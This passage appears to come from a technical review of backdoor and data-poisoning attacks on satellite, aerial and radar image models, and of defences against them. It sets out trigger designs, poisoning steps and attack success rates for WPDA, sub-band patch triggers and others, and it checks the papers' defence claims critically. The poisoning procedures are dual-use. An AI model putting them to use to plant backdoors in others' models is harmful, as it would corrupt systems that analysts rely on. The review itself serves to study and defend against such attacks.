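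Bishoff and colleagues showed that targeted attacks are also possible on overhead images by making a model label foliage as buildings. The success rate also depends on the object's class. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make a model label different objects as road, the success rate was 94.3% for cars, 40.5% for riders and 1.4% for trains.

### No test against defences

Dräger and colleagues call for better defences but do not test WABA against any existing ones, so how well it is hidden from software can only be inferred.

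Neural Cleanse would probably miss WABA's trigger because it covers the whole image and affects every class, so no single class would stand out. A detector that looks for unnatural high frequencies might also find little, since the trigger is coarse. The labels are the attack's weak point, because it mislabels 30% of each class and a defender could look for the mistakes with a filter like the one Tsipras and colleagues used.

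Song and colleagues tested WABA alongside their own attack against five defences, including Neural Cleanse, on ordinary photographs. They report the results only in a bar chart and conclude that their own attack resists the defences better. Their version of WABA had a single target label and a poisoning rate of at most 1%, so even exact figures would not show how the satellite version would fare.

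### Hiding the trigger in fine detail instead

Later wavelet attacks on ordinary photographs avoid the coarse content that WABA changes. Xia and colleagues added the same noise to each of the four parts of a Haar transform and found it hardest to see in the diagonal detail, so WaveAttack places its trigger there. WaveAttack describes this as the first attempt to generate triggers for the high-frequency part of a wavelet transform, although Dräger and colleagues had already blended trigger pictures into the detail.

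The attacker controls training and uses a second network, the generator $g$, to compute a small change to the diagonal coefficients $HH$ of each image:

$$HH' = HH + \alpha\, g(HH)$$

The generator and the classifier learn together. Some triggered images get the target label, while others keep their correct label, so that the features of triggered images blend in with those of clean ones. The strength $\alpha$ is 1 during training and 100 when the attacker uses the backdoor.

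At a poisoning rate of 10%, the success rate was 100% on all four photo datasets, counting only the target label. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 94.55%, compared with 94.59% without an attack. On the ImageNet photographs, the PSNR was 45.6 decibels, compared with 35.2 for WaNet. Xia and colleagues do not specify which strength they used for this measurement. This could matter a lot, because making a change 100 times as large lowers the PSNR by 40 decibels unless pixel values reach their limits.

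The attack got past STRIP, fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and spectral signatures. The frequency-based detector caught 5.7% of its images, more than the 0.1% for WaNet but far fewer than for most of the other attacks compared. However, a trigger in fine detail is easily damaged. Blurring the images with a Gaussian filter reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 16.7%, though it also cut accuracy on clean images to 72.9%. A coarse trigger like WABA's should survive blurring much better. That could be an advantage for satellite images, which people often resample and compress, but it hasn't been tested.

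Xia and colleagues also tried a different family of wavelets and concluded that the choice had a limited effect, although the success rate on CIFAR-100 fell from 100% to 80.4%.

### Two poisoned images in 50,000

WPDA, an attack by Song and colleagues (journal version 2026), needs very few poisoned images and no control over training. It uses wavelet packet decomposition, which splits both the averages and the detail at every level. Two levels divide an image into 16 frequency regions, and three levels divide it into 64.

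The attacker works as follows:

1. Transform all the training images and measure the average content of each region. Exclude the coarsest region, where changes are easy to see.
2. Select the region with the most content in each group of four. For CIFAR-10, this gives four regions.
3. Transform a trigger picture, such as Hello Kitty, and replace all the values in each selected region with their average.
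4. In the poisoned training images, erase the original content of those regions, put the simplified trigger there at high strength, and change the label.
5. To use the backdoor, add the trigger to a new image but keep the image's own content.

Step 3 turns the cartoon into a much simpler, regular pattern. With the Haar wavelet, a constant value $c$ in the diagonal detail adds $c$, $-c$, $-c$ and $c$ to every 2-by-2 block, forming a checkerboard. Constant values in other regions give other regular stripes or checks. Yang and colleagues found that models learn a faint one-pixel checkerboard from very few images, and WPDA may work for a similar reason. Erasing the competing content in step 4 makes the pattern easier to learn.

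On CIFAR-10 with a version of ResNet18, the share of triggered images that received the target label was:

| Poisoned images out of 50,000 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel blending | 4.81% | 7.49% | 26.07% | 56.11% | 94.88% |
| WABA | 5.87% | 10.62% | 68.09% | 86.16% | 99.19% |
| WPDA | 98.12% | 98.71% | 99.80% | 99.76% | 100% |

Two images were also enough to reach 77.50% on a different network, VGG19, and 85.01% on CIFAR-100. WABA did better than pixel blending here, but the two attacks used different trigger pictures, so the comparison doesn't show that the wavelet step caused the improvement.

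Song and colleagues acknowledge that WPDA's images are not the most natural-looking of those they compared, and they give no PSNR. The small number of poisoned images hides the attack better than the trigger's appearance does. When two images were poisoned, activation clustering missed both on each network. STRIP found one of the two on ResNet18 but also flagged 8% of the clean images. When 500 images were poisoned, activation clustering found 497 of them on VGG19, but the three it missed were enough to plant a working backdoor.

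## Later satellite attacks and defences: bands, ground texture and object positions

Brewer's white square and the wavelet trigger WABA would both work on ordinary photographs. Later attacks rely more on features particular to overhead data, such as extra spectral bands, large areas of background and very small objects.

### A white square in 13 bands

*Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery* (Islam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses EuroSAT, a dataset of 27,000 images from the Sentinel-2 satellites. Each image belongs to one of ten classes, such as river, highway or pasture, and has 13 spectral bands. These include red, green and blue, several infrared ranges, and bands for aerosol, water vapour and cirrus (thin, high cloud). Each image is 64 pixels wide, which is 640 metres on the ground at 10 metres per pixel.

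They began with an ordinary *BadNets* attack, putting a white square in the bottom right corner of all 13 bands. They poisoned 10% of the training images in every class and labelled them "river". Their attacker controls training, like a contractor who builds a model for a small local agency. The agency keeps a validation set and rejects the model if its accuracy is too low.

The attack success rate was 100% for every square from 2 by 2 to 10 by 10 pixels, on a small four-layer network and on ResNet-56. Accuracy on clean images stayed within 2 percentage points of the clean models' 93% and 96%. Attacks with the square also succeeded every time on three other datasets, Sat-4, Sat-6 and So2Sat.

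In Brewer's tests, a white square had succeeded anywhere from 0 to 100% of the time. The number of bands is one likely reason for the difference. A white square in a colour picture can look like a roof, but no ordinary surface is as bright as possible in all 13 bands, so the model has nothing to confuse the trigger with. The need for such brightness also makes the trigger hard to build on the ground, where it would have to be 20 to 100 metres wide.

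### Choosing which bands carry the trigger

Islam and colleagues then put the square in only some of the bands. With $x^{(i)}$ for band $i$ of the image and $B$ for the chosen set of bands, the poisoned image is

$$x'^{(i)} = \begin{cases}(1-m)\odot x^{(i)} + m\odot\Delta & \text{if } i \in B\\ x^{(i)} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $m$ is the mask and $\Delta$ the pattern, as for any patch. The attacker chooses $B$ as follows:

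1. Train a clean model.
2. Give it an image with one band intact and the other 12 set to zero.
3. Use Score-CAM, a method for explaining a model's answers, to map which parts of this image support the class "river".
4. Repeat this for every band and call the bands with strong maps important.
5. Put the square in those bands, change the labels to "river", and continue training the model on clean and poisoned images.

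Score-CAM starts from the activation maps $A^k$ in the network's last convolutional layer, which show where each channel responds. It enlarges each map to the size of the image, multiplies the image by it, and runs the result through the model. The probability that the model then gives to class $c$ becomes the map's weight $w_k^c$. The final map is

$$S^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big),$$

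where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If two maps have weights of 0.9 and 0.2, and their values at some pixel are 0.5 and 1, the score there is $0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65$.

For "river", the important bands were red, green, blue, two bands at the edge between red and infrared, and cirrus. Cirrus is an odd result, because water vapour absorbs almost all the light from the ground at that wavelength, so the band shows very little of a river. The procedure may explain it. An image with 12 empty bands is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how it uses the bands together.

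Islam and colleagues also put the square in the seven less important bands to test whether the choice of bands mattered. Both versions of the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, and benign accuracy was between 91% and 94%.

The square is plainly visible in an ordinary colour picture when it is placed in the important bands, which include red, green and blue. Placing it in the less important bands leaves that picture unchanged, so an analyst would have to display those bands to find it.

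Inspecting each band separately could expose either version. Sentinel-2 records its cirrus, aerosol and water vapour bands at 60 metres per pixel, so one measurement covers 6 by 6 pixels of a EuroSAT image. The sensor can't record a sharp 2-by-2-pixel square in those bands.

### The claim that no defence worked

According to the paper's abstract, "no method was able to defend" against the attack on selected bands. The results do not support this. For each defence, the number of trigger sizes at which it worked was:

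| Defence | All bands | Less important bands | Important bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 8 of 35 (four networks) | – | Missed in one example |
| TABOR | 2 of 9 | – | – |
| Activation clustering | 1 of 9 | – | – |
| DeepInspect | 2 of 9 | – | – |
| Pixel Backdoor | 1 of 9 | – | – |
| Fine-pruning | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| GangSweep | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| STRIP | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

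TABOR, DeepInspect, Pixel Backdoor and GangSweep all reconstruct triggers, as Neural Cleanse does. Islam and colleagues give no results on selected bands for activation clustering, DeepInspect or Pixel Backdoor. Their one example for Neural Cleanse used a 9-by-9 square on the small network. Neural Cleanse had detected the all-band version on that network only at that size, so the example shows the largest possible contrast between the two versions.

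STRIP, which blends each incoming image with clean ones, often worked, and Islam and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that it identified the backdoor. Many of its failures were also narrow. They count a failure when the false acceptance rate exceeds 1%. The original work on STRIP defines this rate as the share of triggered images that get past the check. The satellite study instead defines it in terms of wrongly flagged clean images, probably by mistake, because it defines the false rejection rate the same way. If the original meaning applies, five of the six failures on the important bands let through only 1.3% to 7.4% of the triggered images, and only the 3-by-3 square escaped completely.

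Islam and colleagues object that STRIP needs training data or poisoned examples, which users normally lack. But the defender can set STRIP's threshold with clean images alone, and the agency in their scenario has a clean validation set.

The differences between the columns may also be partly chance. STRIP's false acceptance rate with the square in all bands was 0% at 7 by 7 pixels, 3.5% at 8 by 8, 44.7% at 9 by 9 and 0% at 10 by 10. These jumps suggest that results vary a lot between training runs, and the study reports no repeated runs.

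The best evidence that the choice of bands matters comes from repairing the models by retraining them on correctly labelled images that carry the reconstructed trigger. Averaged over the nine sizes, the attack success rate after this repair was:

| | All bands | Less important bands | Important bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 36% | 24% | 84% |
| TABOR | 52% | 21% | 88% |

Many of the individual rates were about 10%. A ten-class model without a backdoor would score roughly that if the test included real rivers, so in those cases the repair probably removed the backdoor completely. However, the test assumes that the defender already knows the target label.

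Islam and colleagues argue that defences such as Neural Cleanse fail because they are designed for triggers that appear in every band. Neural Cleanse uses one mask for all bands, so it cannot replace a pixel in the red band without also replacing it in the infrared. If this were the whole explanation, the square in the less important bands should also have been hard to remove, but it was easier to remove than the square in all bands. Something else must make the square in the important bands hard to remove. The study used only one target label and one division of the bands, so it cannot show what that is.

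More troublingly, it found that an ordinary, fully visible square in all bands evaded most of the defences. Neural Cleanse found the target label for 6 of 9 patch sizes with one network on Sat-4 and for none with another network on Sat-6. Brewer had also found it unreliable on satellite images. Perhaps small patches can change clean land-cover models' predictions too, so the target label does not stand out. Running the defences on a set of clean models would help test this.

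### Triggers that match the ground

Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth Backdoor Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, use the geological information in an image to add a trigger that blends into the background. To strengthen the attack, they apply targeted adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that push an image towards a class the attacker chooses. They then train the model on clean and poisoned images together. They report that the attack is effective and hard to notice.

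The more a trigger looks like natural ground, the more likely clean images are to contain something similar. The attacker then needs the model to learn a finer distinction, like the one between a white square and a white roof. The perturbations may compensate for this by making the real content of the training images harder to learn, as they do in the label-consistent attack.

If the attacker also adds the perturbations to test images, the perturbations may cause errors even without a backdoor. Only a test on a clean model would show how much the backdoor contributes.

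If the trigger takes its texture from the surrounding ground, the pixel changes will differ from image to image, but a trigger made for one image may still work on others, as ISSBA's triggers did on face images.

### Moving the box around an object

An object detector gives each object a class and a bounding box, a rectangle that marks its position. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attack both outputs in *OOBA* (Object Offset Backdoor Attack), which targets object detection from drones. They describe it as the first backdoor method designed for object detection in remote sensing.

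The attacker poisons the training data in two ways. Position Offset moves the labelled box away from the object, so that the trained detector reports the wrong place when the trigger appears. Class Modification changes the object's class label, so that the detector reports the wrong kind of object. Position Offset is new in its label function $c$, which changes the coordinates in the label, whereas the attacks on classifiers change only the class.

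The damage from a shifted box depends on the size of the object. Researchers usually compare a predicted box $P$ with the true box $T$ by their intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P\cap T|}{|P\cup T|}$$

Suppose the attacker moves a box 4 pixels to the right. For a 40 by 40 pixel object, the original and shifted boxes share 1,440 of the 1,760 pixels they cover together, so the IoU is 0.82. For a 10 by 10 pixel object, they share 60 of 140, so the IoU is 0.43. A common rule counts a detection as correct if the IoU is at least 0.5, so the same shift turns only the smaller object into a miss. Many objects in overhead images, such as cars, are very small.

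Small objects also make a backdoor harder to plant, because they contain few pixels for the detector to learn from. Huang and colleagues argue that moving the box helps because it brings in extra background, which is plentiful in overhead images. They tested the attack on two collections of overhead images, NWPU VHR-10 and DIOR, and report that it outperformed earlier attacks.

A person who sees the box on the image might notice that it misses the object. The shift would not affect software that only counts objects, but it would affect a system that uses the coordinates to aim a camera.

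### Noise in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwaves and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Its images have a grainy noise called speckle, which multiplies the brightness of a surface instead of adding to it. A common model of speckle is a Gamma distribution with mean $\mu$ and shape $L$, which has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{L}}.$$

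With $L = 3$, brightness typically varies by about 58 around a mean of 100, but by only about 6 around a mean of 10. A trigger that changes pixels by 15 would therefore disappear in a bright area but could stand out on dark water.

In *CMo-IABA*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a genetic algorithm to search for faint triggers for radar images. They start with random combinations of pixels with added Gaussian noise. The algorithm then combines and mutates these candidates to achieve a high attack success rate and a small $L_2$ norm, which measures the overall change to the image. It must also keep the backdoored model's error on clean images close to that of a clean model.

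The two aims conflict, so the algorithm keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on both. Suppose trigger A succeeds 90% of the time with a norm of 3, B 95% with a norm of 5, and C 88% with a norm of 4. A beats C on both aims, so the algorithm discards C. It keeps A and B because A is fainter and B is more reliable.

Zeng and colleagues tested six kinds of network on two datasets, one of ships and one of military vehicles (MSTAR). They report higher success rates and smaller norms than five earlier attacks. The norm is a questionable measure of invisibility here, because a change of 15 counts the same in a bright area as in a dark one.

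They also call their work the first on backdoors in radar image classifiers. It appeared in a journal in July 2026. Six months earlier, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had released *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, which presents a defence against such backdoors.

### Defences made for satellite and radar models

GangSweep, one of the defences in the EuroSAT study, trains a generator to find small image changes that make a model output a suspected target label. In a backdoored model, these changes are much the same for every image, so the method looks for a shared trigger. It doesn't need the original training data.

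*Detecting trojans in satellite imagery AI applications* (Vaidyanathan and Danet, 2022) also uses generative adversarial networks to detect backdoored models. The method does not depend on the model's architecture and makes no firm assumptions about the trigger's size or pattern, the target classes or how the attacker adds the trigger. It was 89% accurate on a land-use classification task.

How useful the detector would be depends on how rare backdoors are. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 downloaded models have one, and the detector correctly classifies 89% of backdoored models and 89% of clean ones. It would flag about 9 backdoored models and 109 clean ones. An alarm would then be a reason to examine a model more closely, but not to reject it.

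*Backdoor Defense for Remote Sensing Scene Classification Model Via Distributed Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses contrastive learning to defend satellite scene classifiers against backdoors. Contrastive learning trains a model to place related images close together in feature space and unrelated ones further apart. If the training treats a forest image with a trigger and the same image without it as related, the model learns to ignore the trigger.

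ContraFL, a defence for general image models, shows one way to do this. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense method in federated learning based on contrastive training*, designed it for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without sharing their images. Each trains on its own data and sends its weight changes to a central server. In ContraFL, the server trains generators to recreate possible triggers and sends the generators to the participants, who add the triggers to their own images. Contrastive training then breaks up the cluster that triggered images form in feature space.

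Federated learning appeals to owners of radar data because they can keep their images private, but it also prevents the server from checking those images for poison. The defence by Hou and colleagues, called NADAFD, works in rounds:

1. The server applies a Haar wavelet transform to each participant's weight changes and looks for places where the participants differ unusually.
2. It creates training images with simulated speckle and an added pattern, and sends them to the participants.
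3. The participants train on these images as well as their own.
4. The server gives less weight to participants whose updates or predictions shift sharply from round to round, and ignores those above a threshold.

On MSTAR, with 10% of the malicious participants' images poisoned, the attack succeeded 3.2% of the time with this defence, 10.7% with the best of the other defences, and 88.5% when the server simply averaged all the updates. With 30% poisoned, the rates were 8.9%, 22.9% and 97.3%. Accuracy on clean images was also slightly higher with this defence than with plain averaging.

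The formula for the images in step 2 casts doubt on these results:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x\odot(1+N) + \xi\,T\odot M$$

$N$ is the simulated speckle, $M$ is a mask from step 1, and $\xi$ sets the strength. The paper defines $T$ as "the trigger pattern" and also uses $T$ for the attacker's trigger. A real server would not know that pattern, and the method description does not explain how the server could find it. If the experiments used the attacker's own trigger, the participants trained on it with correct labels, which would make the backdoor much easier to remove.

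The tests also used a simple attack, in which the trigger was a bright spot of 3 by 3 pixels and the labels were changed. Hou and colleagues say they hid the spot in the image's low frequencies, but this is hard to reconcile with its size, because such a small spot contains nearly all frequencies. The tests don't show how NADAFD would perform against a trigger that varies from image to image.

### Which designs researchers have carried over

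Few of the designs developed for photographs have reached satellite or radar images as attacks in their own right:

| Design | Use on satellite, aerial or radar images |
|---|---|
| Visible patch | Built on. Islam and colleagues cite *BadNets* and vary the bands that carry the patch. |
| Blending | Used for comparison. Dräger and colleagues blended pixels directly to test what WABA's wavelet step adds. |
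| Text in the last bits | None known |
| Label-consistent attack | No direct version known. Lanier and colleagues kept correct labels, but their patches barely worked. |
| Hidden trigger | None known |
| Sleeper Agent | None known |
| WaNet | Used for comparison by Dräger and colleagues, and as a test attack in *CLIP-Inspector*. |
| Input-aware attack | None known |
| ISSBA | None known |

Citations alone would overstate the influence of earlier backdoor attacks on these later ones. The radar study by Zeng and colleagues cites WaNet, the input-aware attack, ISSBA, the hidden-trigger attack and an early version of the label-consistent attack, but its trigger comes from a genetic search. Hua and colleagues use adversarial perturbations much as the label-consistent attack does, but this similarity does not prove influence.

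*SRAW-Attack* (2026) warps radar images to fool a model trained without poisoned data, so it is an adversarial-example attack, not a backdoor. It also reports that a radar classifier paid more attention to the background than to the target. If that is common, background triggers may work well on radar images.

None of these satellite and radar studies tests the hidden-trigger attack, and this may be the most worrying gap. The attack depends on knowing the victim's pre-trained network, and satellite developers often rely on shared ones. A remote sensing foundation model, a large network pre-trained on satellite images for others to adapt, would give an attacker one feature space to target in many victims' models.

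To use ISSBA on 13-band satellite images, an attacker would have to redesign and retrain its encoder, which handles three colour channels. The encoder would also have to preserve the natural relations between bands, or a defender could find the trigger by checking whether each pixel's spectrum matches a real material.
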